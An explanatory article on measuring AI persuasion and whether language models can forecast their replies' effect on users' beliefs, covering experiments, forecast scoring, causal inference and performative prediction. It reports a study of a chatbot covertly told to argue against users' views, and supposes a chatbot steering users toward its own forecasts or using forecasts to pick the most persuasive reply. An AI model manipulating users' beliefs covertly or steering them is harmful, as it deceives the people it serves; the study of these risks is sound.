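# Can a language model forecast how much its replies will change a user's beliefs?

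## How belief change and forecasts of it are measured

A large language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes replies to what a user types. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. People sometimes change their beliefs about a tax, a candidate or a conspiracy theory after talking with a chatbot, particularly when someone has instructed it to argue for one side. Social scientists have been measuring the size of these changes for several years. A newer question is whether a language model can estimate from a conversation how much a given reply will change the user's beliefs, ideally before the user has answered.

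A developer could use forecasts of belief change to cap the total change a model may cause in one user, or have the model flag replies that are forecast to sway someone strongly. The same forecasts would also help a model pick the reply that sways the user most. How much these uses matter depends on how good the forecasts are, and judging that requires a trustworthy measurement of how much people's beliefs changed and a rule for comparing the forecast with it.

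### The standard experiment

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026), a large set of experiments from the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, follows the usual procedure for measuring persuasion. Participants recruited through the survey site Prolific each rated a statement about UK policy on three items, scored from 0 to 100, and the average was their starting attitude. Software then randomly assigned each participant to a text conversation with an AI instructed to change their mind, a human with the same task, or, for the control group, ChatGPT-4o on a neutral, non-political topic. The persuasive conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Afterward, everyone answered the same three items again. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) used the same before-and-after scale.

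A person's belief shift is their second rating minus their first. Suppose the average rating rises from 40 to 55 in the persuasion group and from 40 to 42 in the control group. The average belief shifts are 15 and 2 points, so the average persuasive effect, the part of the shift that the conversation caused, is 13 points.

The control group matters because ratings change for reasons other than the arguments. Someone whose first answer is unusually low, because of a bad mood or a misclick, will tend to give a higher one next time. This is regression to the mean, and *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026), a paper on how language models revise their forecasts, describes it as a long-known problem when relating a change to its starting value. Because people are assigned to groups at random, the control group's ratings change about as much as the persuaded group's would have without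 the arguments. Subtracting the control group's change from the persuaded group's removes this effect.

Subtraction does not remove every bias that comes from asking people the same question twice. They may guess what the researchers hope to see and answer accordingly, or repeat their first answer to look consistent. There is little evidence that this distorts results much. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a study of automated nuclear systems that also questioned people repeatedly, cites an experiment by Mummolo and Peterson, who varied how much respondents knew about the researchers' hypotheses and found that it hardly changed the effects. Hackenburg and colleagues also argue that part of the AI's effect was still there months later, which is hard to explain if participants were just being polite.

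In practice, researchers estimate the effect with a regression instead of subtracting two averages. Hackenburg and colleagues fitted one that predicts the second rating from the first rating, the policy issue, the number of conversations the participant had already had and the assigned group, while allowing for differences between individual persuaders and participants. The coefficient for the assigned group is the effect, averaged over many people. The effect on one person cannot be observed, because nobody can have both the persuasive and the control conversation at the same time.

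### How large the effects are

Under these conditions, conversations with an AI change people's views quite a lot. *Just the Facts* (2026), on dialogues that reduce belief in conspiracy theories, compares three experiments with their own control groups and finds average effects of about 13 to 17 points. Effects on political views vary more. Smithsonian Magazine, reporting on studies of AI and voters, describes average shifts of ten points in candidate ratings before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, roughly 10 to 14 points on legalising psychedelics in a smaller American experiment, and little more than two points in an American candidate experiment.

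Until recently, it was unclear whether an AI persuades better than a person. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies found by May 2025, with 17,422 participants in total. The average difference between AI and human persuaders was almost zero (0.02 standard deviations, where a standard deviation is the typical spread of people's answers). The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and results varied widely between studies.

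The June 2026 experiments used newer models and much stronger human debaters, and included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before their second attempt, they practised against the AI that had beaten them.

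| Persuader | Average effect compared with control (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Crowd workers who did best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

The AI figure is the average for the first two of the four studies. No individual human's estimate exceeded it. The highest was 9.9 points, for a coached debater.

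Hackenburg and colleagues favour volume as the explanation for the AI's advantage. The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its fact-checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in effect. Counting only accurate claims predicted the effect less well. The link between claim count and effect is encouraging for forecasting, because a reader can count the claims in a reply before the user responds. But the 89% figure is based on group averages, and a cue that separates groups very well can still be a poor predictor of who within a group will change their beliefs.

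A forecast may also need to cover behavior as well as survey answers, and how long the effects last. In the last study, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the donated share by 21.3 percentage points over the control group, while professional fundraisers raised it by 6.6. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months after the attitude studies, the AI's effect among those who replied had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

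### Persuasion in ordinary use

All the participants above were paid to have a conversation on a set topic, whereas ordinary users ask chatbots for things like recipes and help with spreadsheets. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much a chatbot could change such users' views. They built their own chatbot platform and recruited registered voters from three American states. After giving the voters four weeks to get used to the service, they randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. One group kept the unmodified chatbot. Another unknowingly got a version with hidden instructions to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income (regular, unconditional cash payments to everybody), briefly and only when the conversation offered a natural opening. The third group used the unmodified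 chatbot for the whole eight weeks and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one overt conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues estimate that if the basic-income question had been a ballot measure, the overt conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the stealth persuasion by 1, which they could not distinguish from zero.

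The same two models could persuade people when the conversation was about basic income from the start, moving them by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations in a separate test. Part of the problem in the stealth group was that the chatbot had few openings to bring up the topic. It raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the topic, even though the researchers had chosen an issue related to jobs and money and had added conversation starters partway through to create more openings.

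The rarity of persuasive conversations does not fully explain the small stealth effect. Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on people who received the assigned argument because of their group at 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the overt effect. Users whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. A likely reason is that passing remarks have little persuasive effect. The sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words per stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat.

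Converting the study's five-point answer scale to 100 points makes its results comparable with the other experiments. On that scale, the overt conversation shifted beliefs by about 12 points, close to what Hackenburg and colleagues measured, and the stealth campaign shifted them by about 1. A forecaster that applied what it had learned from survey experiments to everyday chats would therefore start roughly 11 points too high. A model forecasting the effect of its own reply can see whether that reply mentions the topic, so users who never encountered the topic need not mislead it. It is harder for the model to recognise that two sentences on basic income in an answer about budgeting may shift beliefs by perhaps 2 points, when fifteen minutes of argument on the same subject shifts them by 12.

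The effect in ordinary use could be larger or smaller than 1 point. The stealth instructions were deliberately restrained, and a company less worried about being caught could push harder. But the researchers paid people to use the chatbot and picked an issue on which opinions should be easy to change.

### Scoring a forecast

Most of the vocabulary for judging forecasts comes from meteorology. A working group of the World Meteorological Organization lists bias, association, accuracy and skill as separate qualities of a forecast, and a forecaster can do well on one and badly on another. For example, suppose five users each rate a statement before and after a conversation, and two forecasters predict how much each user's belief will shift. One forecaster exaggerates the shifts, and the other predicts the same shift for every user.

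| User | Before | After | Belief shift | Exaggerating forecaster | Flat forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 48 | −2 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 30 | 31 | 1 | 12 | 6 |
| C | 62 | 67 | 5 | 20 | 6 |
| D | 45 | 54 | 9 | 28 | 6 |
| E | 20 | 37 | 17 | 44 | 6 |

Correlation measures whether higher forecasts go with larger shifts, on a scale from −1 to +1. The exaggerating forecaster has a correlation of 1 and ranks all five users correctly, even though it predicts a 44-point shift for a user who moves 17 points. EUMeTrain's *Correlation coefficient*, a training page for meteorologists, notes that linear bias doesn't affect correlation. Correlation is undefined for the flat forecaster because its forecasts never vary.

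The other scores are based on the error, which is the forecast minus the actual shift. Directional bias is the average error, so forecasts that are too high and too low cancel out. It is +16 points for the exaggerating forecaster and 0 for the flat one. Mean absolute error averages the sizes of the errors, ignoring their signs, and is 16 points for the exaggerating forecaster and 5.6 for the flat one. Root mean squared error is the square root of the average squared error, which is 17.3 points for the exaggerating forecaster and 6.6 for the flat one. Squaring gives large errors more weight. The US National Weather Service's *Glossary Forecast Verification Metrics* warns that this may encourage cautious forecasts, since a forecaster that stays near the middle rarely misses by much.

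The mean squared error equals the square of the bias plus the variance of the errors, as teaching slides from the Developmental Testbed Center (2018), an American weather-modelling centre, explain. For the exaggerating forecaster, that is 300 = 16² + 44. Taking 16 points off each of its forecasts would remove the bias but leave a root mean squared error of 6.6, the same as the flat forecaster's. Its forecasts are also spread twice as widely as the real shifts, so subtracting 10 from each original forecast and halving the result would make all five correct. No such correction would help the flat forecaster, because its forecasts contain no information about who will move.

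In practice, the best model can depend on which score is used. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) had six language models simulate how people would change their stance, and found that mean absolute error and the average difference from the human answers did not always agree. The simulated changes were slightly larger than the human ones on average, but they varied less, which brings the models closer to the flat forecaster. People who did change their minds tended to move further than the models simulated.

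The Brier score is the usual measure for forecasts of a yes-or-no event, such as whether a user's belief will move by at least ten points. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

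A forecaster can get a low Brier score without being able to tell which conversations will change beliefs. If only 2% of conversations move the user's belief by ten points, always forecasting "0%" gives a Brier score of 0.02. The Brier skill score therefore compares the forecaster with a reference, usually one that always gives the event's overall frequency as its forecast. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to the reference's. Perfect forecasts score 1, forecasts as accurate as the reference score 0, and less accurate ones score below 0. Always forecasting "0%" in this example scores slightly below 0.

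*Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) tested forecasts of belief change on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion and award a badge called a delta to anyone who changes it. The researchers cut discussions off partway through and asked two Llama 3.1 models whether a delta would follow. The larger model had a Brier score of 0.312, worse than answering 50% every time, and a skill score of −0.350. After the researchers rescaled its answers using a small amount of data, the Brier score improved to 0.238 and the skill score to −0.030, still slightly worse than the reference forecast. These models are old, so their scores don't show what current models can do. But the improvement does show that much of a bad score can come from forecasts that are too high or too low overall. Rescaling normally keeps forecasts in the same order, so the model probably got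 little better at distinguishing who would be persuaded.

Statisticians call accuracy about level calibration and accuracy about order discrimination. Efthimiou, Hoogland and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice*, define discrimination as the ability to rank people correctly and calibration as agreement between predictions and outcomes: among patients given a 30% chance of an event, 30% should have it. The exaggerating forecaster discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated, while the flat forecaster is right on average but cannot discriminate at all. Mean absolute error and root mean squared error mix the two qualities, so neither score alone can show which one a forecaster lacks. According to *Calibration*, a paper on medical prediction, systematic reviews have found that studies assess calibration far less often than discrimination.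 Omitting calibration would be a mistake when forecasts are used for a cap on influence, because someone has to set the cap in points.

Efthimiou and colleagues also show that a model can predict outcomes well but predict the effect of a treatment poorly. They simulated 1,000 patients, so that they knew each one's true benefit from a treatment, and fitted two prediction models. One was slightly better at predicting patients' outcomes, with a root mean squared error of 1.03 against 1.08, but far worse at predicting how much the treatment had helped, with an error of 0.42 against 0.12. The same can happen with belief forecasts, because most people's second rating is close to their first. A forecaster who knows that a user started at 20 and guesses 22 will often look accurate, regardless of what the chatbot wrote.

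## What exactly is being forecast

A forecast of how much a reply will change a user's belief could refer to three different numbers. Suppose a user rates the statement "The city should ban cars from its centre" at 40 out of 100, and a chatbot has drafted a reply in favour of the ban. The first number is the change in the user's rating after reading the reply. If the new rating is 52, the change is 12 points. The second is the reply's average effect across many people, who might rate the statement 6 points higher after reading it than after reading a neutral reply. The third is the reply's effect on this particular user, compared with the neutral reply. If the user would have answered 43 after the neutral reply, that effect is 9 points. A forecaster can get any one of these right and the other two wrong.

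A person's next rating is the easiest thing to forecast, at least for someone who knows their previous one. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* compared six models with 391 people who had read Reddit comments on three topics. Five of the models predicted people's final stances with no consistent bias in either direction when they had each person's real starting stance, but the predictions failed altogether without it.

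Marketing researchers have the same problem. According to *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021), a program can predict who will buy something more easily than whom an advertisement will cause to buy it. Predicting purchases can still work well for choosing whom to target if the same traits affect both who buys and whom the advertisement influences. A similar approach has worked badly in customer retention, where targeting makes some customers more likely to leave.

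In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people discuss everyday questions with a chatbot and rate their beliefs before and after. They then asked four models to predict each person's second rating from the first rating and the transcript. Subtracting the first rating from the predicted second rating gives a predicted belief shift, which is different from a persuasive effect.

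### The effect on one user

Holland (1986) gave the standard definition of an individual effect in *Statistics and Causal Inference*. Each user *u* has two potential ratings: Y₁(u), the rating they would give after the reply, and Y₀(u), the rating they would give after some alternative. The individual effect is

Y₁(u) − Y₀(u).

Only one of the two ratings ever happens, so nobody can observe the difference. Holland calls this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference".

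The definition requires an alternative, and the size of the effect depends on which one you choose. The draft about cars had an effect of 9 points compared with a neutral reply, but only 2 compared with another persuasive draft that would have taken the user to 50. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) used control conversations on unrelated topics, such as whether dogs are better than cats. That is a sensible baseline for the effect of a whole conversation, but a model choosing between two drafts needs to compare them with each other.

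Even with the alternative fixed, the effect on one person can vary with the time of the study, chance and measurement error, as Bynum, Perrett and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom*. They show that reasonable definitions of the effect can give it opposite signs for the same person. For belief forecasts, the practical choice is to forecast the expected difference, which averages over this variation.

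### What randomising replies can recover

Randomly sending some users the draft and others a neutral reply measures the draft's average effect, but not how the effect varies between people. Suppose 40% of users agree with the ban after the neutral reply and 50% agree after the draft. The results would be the same whether the draft convinced 10% of users and put nobody off, or convinced 50% and put off 40%.

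*Enhanced inference for distributions and quantiles of individual treatment effects* (2024) calls this partial identification, meaning that the data limit how much the effect can vary between users but don't determine how much it does. In the example, the share of users whom the draft convinced must be between 10% and 50%. If ratings are more spread out in one group than in the other, the effect can't be the same for everyone, as *Beyond Conditional Averages* (2022) explains, but equal spreads don't prove that it is the same.

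Knowing more about each user helps, but it still gives an average over similar people. Vegetabile (2021), in *On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects" and "Individual Treatment Effects"*, gives an example in which the effect on each person depends on two traits, and researchers have recorded only one. The individual effects vary widely, and with Vegetabile's numbers about 36% of people have a negative one. But with the right correlation between the traits, the average effect is exactly 1 at every level of the recorded trait, so a researcher would wrongly conclude that everyone responds alike.

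Two forecasters with different information about the same person can also make different forecasts and each be right about the average effect for the group they have in mind. In another of Vegetabile's examples, a person who scores 2 on each of two traits belongs to one group with an average effect of 5 and another with an average effect of −1. The true effect on that person is at least 1.

The same limit applies to a language model. Even a perfect forecaster that sees only the conversation can predict only the average effect of a reply on all users who would have written those messages. Its forecast can't account for something the messages don't reveal about a particular user, such as an argument about parking the day before.

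Researchers can still check such forecasts in batches. They could collect 400 conversations in which the model forecasts that its draft will have an effect of about 10 points, then send the draft in a random half of them and a neutral reply in the rest. If the average effect is 8 points, the forecasts were 2 points too high on average. Repeating this at other forecast levels would show whether larger forecasts go with larger effects.

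Researchers could also randomise the same person many times, as health researchers do in micro-randomised trials. *Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes* (2019) describes these trials as randomising each participant hundreds or thousands of times. In the example in *Assessing Time-Varying Causal Effect Moderation in Mobile Health* (2016), a smartphone programme for students could follow its afternoon and evening questionnaires with either a mindfulness message or general health information. Researchers could then compare how much students smoked before the next questionnaire.

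A chatbot could randomise its replies in a similar way to find out in which contexts persuasion works best, but the results would still be averages over people and occasions. To measure the effect on one person by trying one reply and then the other, you have to assume that the person responds the same way on both occasions and that the first reply has no lasting effect. Holland notes that people make this kind of assumption about a light switch without thinking. It is much less plausible for an argument, because the user can't unread it.

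### Persuadable people and persuasive replies

Persuasive effects vary between people, because some are easier to persuade than others, and between replies to the same person, because one wording may work better than another. In the invented example below, a forecaster predicts the variation between people very well but cannot predict the variation between replies.

| User | Effect of a reply with statistics | Effect of a reply with a personal story | Forecast for either reply |
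|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| 4 | 16 | 14 | 15 |

Across the eight combinations of user and reply, the forecasts have a correlation of 0.96 with the true effects. But the forecaster gives both replies the same score for any given user, so a model using it to pick the more persuasive one would do no better than picking at random. Picking correctly for each user would raise the average effect from 7.75 points to 9.25. An ordinary experiment wouldn't show which reply to pick either, because both have the same average effect across users.

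This forecaster would be useful for capping the model's influence, since it identifies the users the model is likely to sway most. But it wouldn't help someone make the model more persuasive by choosing among drafts. So the correlation across many users doesn't show whether a forecaster is dangerous in that way.

To test forecasts of the variation between replies, you need several replies to the same person. On the forum r/ChangeMyView, many people answer each post, and only some earn a delta for changing the poster's view. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, collected 3,016 pairs of replies to the same post in which only one earned a delta. Knowing which posters are persuadable doesn't help predict which reply earned the delta, because each poster contributes equal numbers of successes and failures.

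Eight models judged each reply separately, playing the part of the poster. They were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. The models picked up on some of the right cues, such as length and links to evidence. But replies that used different words from the original post were more likely to persuade people and less likely to persuade the models.

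*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) reports a similar result for a model judging single exchanges from the forum. The model was right 53.6% of the time and was strongly biased towards answering that the view hadn't changed. The six models in the study of 391 people also failed to rank comments by how convincing the participants found them. This is weaker evidence because a comment people call convincing may not be the one that changed their minds. The participants also disagreed with each other about the comments much more than the models did, which suggests that the best wording depends on the reader.

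An older study, *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016), found that successful replies were easier to predict than persuadable posters. A simple statistical model trained on pairs of similar replies from the forum identified the successful one 65.1% of the time, compared with about 60% for just picking the longer reply. Predictions of which posters would change their minds at all scored 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, and human readers did no better than chance at a similar task.

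The two tasks differ too much for the scores to show which kind of variation is generally easier to predict. Tan and colleagues also don't claim that the wording caused the success. Nobody randomised the replies, and in busy discussions the first two people to answer were three times as likely to earn a delta as the tenth.

### Timing

An advance forecast can use the conversation so far and the draft reply. An after-the-fact estimate can also use what the user wrote next, and an answer like "I hadn't thought of that" reveals a lot about whether the user's beliefs changed. The models in the study by Shen and colleagues had the finished transcript, so their results don't measure how well they would have done before each reply was sent. The models that Chen and colleagues tested had only the post and the reply, which is much closer to an advance forecast. A developer needs an advance forecast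 to block a reply, but an after-the-fact estimate is good enough for keeping a running total of how much a user's beliefs have changed.

A forecast should also specify when the belief will be measured. Shen and colleagues took the second rating right after the conversation, and they acknowledge that it may partly reflect "transient compliance". In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's effect had mostly faded some months later, so a forecast that was almost exactly right for the first day could be far too high for the following year. Moore and colleagues found that people whose beliefs changed a lot during a conversation tended to change early and then drift partway back before it ended.

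### Hard cases

Suppose a user is halfway through a convincing article when the chatbot replies. Their rating rises from 30 to 50, but it would have reached 50 without the reply. The belief shift is 20 points and the individual effect is zero, so the correct forecast is 50 for the next rating and 0 for the effect. An influence budget based on belief shifts would count the shift caused by the article against the model.

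Conversely, a reply can have an effect by preventing a change. Suppose a user's confidence that a vaccine is safe is at 80, and an alarming video they just watched would have lowered it to 60. The chatbot explains what the video got wrong, and the user stays at 80. The reply had an effect of 20 points, but a system that measures only belief shifts will miss it. It will also miss the effect when the reply is false and the video was right.

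Politeness is harder to deal with. Suppose a user privately still thinks 40 but answers 50 because the chatbot made an effort. If users are equally polite after a neutral conversation, comparing the ratings after both kinds of conversation removes the problem. If they are polite only when someone has argued with them, the comparison can't distinguish the extra 10 points from persuasion. A forecast of a 10-point increase would then be correct for the rating, since the reply did raise it, but wrong for what the user believes.

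Asking people how persuasive a message was is probably a worse measure. Hölbling and colleagues note that such ratings may overstate persuasion because people give socially desirable answers. Politeness is less likely to explain real choices, such as donations.

A forecast needs to specify when the user's belief will be measured, because a reply's effect can change over time. For example, a reply might have no effect on the day but shift the user's belief by perhaps 8 points a week later, after a news story reminds them of it. The later effect is harder to attribute to the reply, because by then the user may have had several more conversations, some of which they started because of the first. *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (2025) develops methods for long-term effects of this kind in micro-randomised trials.

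### When the forecast changes the outcome

Suppose a developer limits the forecast effect of any reply to 10 points. The model drafts a reply with a forecast of 14, rewrites it until the forecast is 8, and sends the new version. The user's belief moves 7 points more than it would have after a neutral reply. This doesn't show that 14 was too high, because that forecast was for the original draft. The model never sent that draft, so the user gave neither of the two ratings that define its effect.

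Rewriting every draft with a forecast above 10 makes the forecaster hard to evaluate. Users only receive replies with forecasts of 10 or less, so mistakes in higher forecasts never show up in the data. If the forecaster gives 14 to drafts that would have an effect of 3, the model will keep rewriting harmless replies indefinitely. To detect such mistakes, researchers would have to send some high-forecast drafts at random, presumably to people who have agreed to be in an experiment.

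Computer scientists call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is about. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a video site that predicts you will like a video, displays it prominently and so makes you more likely to watch it. A prediction can also make its outcome less likely, as when a traffic app predicts that a road will be empty and drivers fill it as a result.

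Standard machine learning assumes that the data stay the same whichever model you choose. The theory of performative prediction, introduced in 2020, drops this assumption. Here θ is a model's settings, and D(θ) is the data that result from using that model. The goal is to minimise Risk(θ, D(θ)), the model's average error on the data it helps to produce. In the chatbot example, changing the forecaster changes which drafts the chatbot rewrites, and therefore which conversations take place.

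A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower error on the data that the first model's use produces. A stable model may not be the best one available, because a different model would produce different data and might have a lower error on that data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers. The forecaster that overrates harmless drafts could be stable, since the conversations it leads to never provide evidence against its forecasts.

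The theory also shows that predictions can become more accurate through learning, which means predicting the existing data better, or through steering, which means changing the data so that they are easier to predict. Steering is a reason to be cautious about rewarding a chatbot for accurate self-forecasts. The chatbot could learn more about its users, but it could also write bland replies and forecast no change, or forecast a large change and then argue until the user's beliefs have moved that far.

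Showing the forecast to the user creates a more direct feedback loop. Suppose a label reads "This reply is likely to shift your view by 10 points", and the user becomes wary and moves only 4. A label of 4 would make them less wary, and they might move 7.6. If the shift always equals 10 minus 0.6 times the number on the label, a label of 6.25 is accurate, because 10 − 0.6 × 6.25 = 6.25.

Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon proved in the 1950s that some forecast will equal the outcome it leads to whenever the outcome lies within fixed limits and responds continuously to the forecast. For a single number, the proof can be shown by graphing the outcome against the forecast in a square. Any unbroken line from the left side to the right must touch the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome.

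A user's response may not vary smoothly with the label. Someone might ignore any reply labelled above 5 points but move 8 points otherwise. A label of 5 or less would then be too low and a label above 5 too high, so no single number would be accurate. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate prediction is always possible in a statistical sense, no matter how the predictions influence people, but adds that such predictions are often undesirable. For example, a label predicting that people will be persuaded could be perfectly accurate because reading it persuades them.

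## Predicting the average effect of a message on many people

Forecasts of average effects are easy to check because social scientists have already measured the effects of many messages in randomised experiments. Anyone who claims to know what persuades people can test that claim by predicting the results.

### How well people do it

Political campaigns pay consultants to predict how well messages will persuade people. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues tested how accurate such predictions are, in a study described in Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024). They collected 172 written messages that campaigners had used on 21 issues, such as legalising marijuana and cancelling student debt. They randomly assigned 23,167 people to read either messages on three of the issues or, in a control group, no messages. They also asked 1,524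 political professionals and 21,247 members of the public to predict how effective the messages were.

Both groups did barely better than chance. Most of the professionals (91%) said they were directly involved in developing messages, but neither experience nor knowledge of the issue made them more accurate. The public also thought other people were easier to persuade than they were.

Pooled forecasts about a wider range of research look better. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) studied forecasts of the results of 100 projects. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast for each effect was a fairly good guide to the result. Academics were slightly more accurate than others, though expertise in the particular field didn't help. More confident forecasters tended to be less accurate.

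### Simulating an experiment with GPT-4

In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Nature, 2026), Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Ghezae and Willer gave the same kind of task to GPT-4, a model from 2023. They built an archive of 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The original researchers had all registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the results that worked.

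The team didn't ask GPT-4 for the effects directly. It used the model to act out each experiment:

1. Give GPT-4 the demographic profile of an imaginary participant, for example a 45-year-old Republican woman.
2. Add the text that one of the experimental groups read, and the survey question.
3. Record the answer that GPT-4 expects this person to give.
4. Repeat this for a representative range of profiles and for every group in the experiment, and average the answers within each group.
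5. Subtract one group's average from the other's to get the predicted effect.

Suppose that in the real experiment the control group averages 40 out of 100 and the group that read the message averages 46, while GPT-4's imaginary participants average 52 and 64. GPT-4's averages are too high by 12 points for the control group and 18 for the message group. Subtracting the control average from the message average to get the effect removes the 12 points of error that both groups share. GPT-4 therefore predicts an effect of 12 points when the real effect is 6, which is the right direction but double the size.

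A model can therefore misjudge what people think and still predict what will change their minds. It can also describe people's views accurately but fail to predict how a message will change them. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found only a weak correlation between how realistic a model's simulated answers were and how accurately it estimated effects. Choosing models and prompts for their realism sometimes made the estimates less accurate. The pattern held in two further experiments covering 12 and 27 countries.

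GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects. An earlier version of the paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, covered 476 effects and 105,165 participants and reported a correlation of 0.85. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies in that version, and in the published paper it remained high for studies that had not been published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended. This suggests that GPT-4 was not just remembering results it had read during training. Several models with publicly available weights also predicted the effects well.

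The predicted sizes were much less accurate. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, wrote in an article about the paper for The Conversation that GPT-4's predicted effects were around twice as big as the real ones, much like those of the exaggerating forecaster in the earlier example of five users. Halving the predictions would correct most of the overestimation, but they would still be imprecise. With a correlation of 0.85, even the best rescaling leaves errors about half as large as the spread of the real effects.

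GPT-4's predictions correlated less strongly with the measured effects in a second archive, which held 606 effects from 15 megastudies. A megastudy is a very large experiment that compares many treatments at once, often on the same outcome. The correlations were similar to those of pooled expert forecasts.

On the main archive, too, GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. Bickley reports that combining the two worked better than either alone, which suggests that GPT-4 and the human forecasters made somewhat different mistakes. An earlier paper by Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), *Can large language models help predict results*, found a similar result for a single large experiment about emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlations were 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for 119 pooled experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5, the previous generation.

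Ashokkumar and colleagues also surveyed 460 social scientists about how they might use such predictions and what worried them. The team went on to test uses such as trying out treatments before an expensive study, choosing among treatments and spotting published effects that need replication. To examine the risks, it tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. A model that refuses to write anti-vaccine posts may still rank existing ones by how much damage they would do, so, as Bickley points out, a safeguard that blocks only the writing of harmful messages misses this use.

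### Newer models

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) tested six models newer than GPT-4 on economics studies, nearly all of them randomised trials. Vivalt gave the models the researchers' advance plans but no web access, and used only studies whose results came out after the reported end of each model's training data. The models predicted each effect, with a range of uncertainty, without simulating any participants.

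The full sample has 1,459 effects from 36 papers. The table covers the 862 effects from 21 papers released since May 2026, which all six models could attempt. Errors are in standard deviations of the outcome.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict zero | 0.0400 | 0.20 |
| Predict the average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 | 0.17 |
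| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0235 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0233 | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0226 | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 | 0.15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 0.15 |

GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error is 39% lower than that of a forecaster who always predicts the average effect in the other papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or a little under 2 points out of 100, which is about a seventh of the effect that Velez and colleagues measured for an overt conversation. The root mean squared error is much higher than the median because the models were badly wrong about a few papers. The effects were also modest, with a typical size of 0.20 standard deviations. That is the root mean squared error of always predicting zero, and GPT-6 Astra's root mean squared error is almost three quarters as large.

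Part of that error comes from sampling noise in the trials, which no forecaster could predict. When Vivalt subtracted this noise for the effects with a known standard error, GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error fell to 0.0145, compared with 0.0323 for predicting the other papers' average.

The doubling seen with GPT-4 has mostly disappeared in newer models. Vivalt fitted a line to each model's predictions and the real results, and the slopes for the three most recent were between 0.86 and 0.90. At these slopes, when one prediction is 10 points higher than another, the real effect is about 9 points higher on average, instead of the 10 points expected with a slope of 1.

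It's unclear how much of this improvement comes from better models, because Vivalt also used different experiments and asked for the effects directly. Simulated participants can still get the size of an effect wrong. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used simulated participants to re-run three experiments on foreign-policy decisions, some with individuals and some with groups. The simulations got the direction of the effects right, but Zhu and colleagues are more cautious about the sizes and recommend using the simulations to find treatments worth testing on people.

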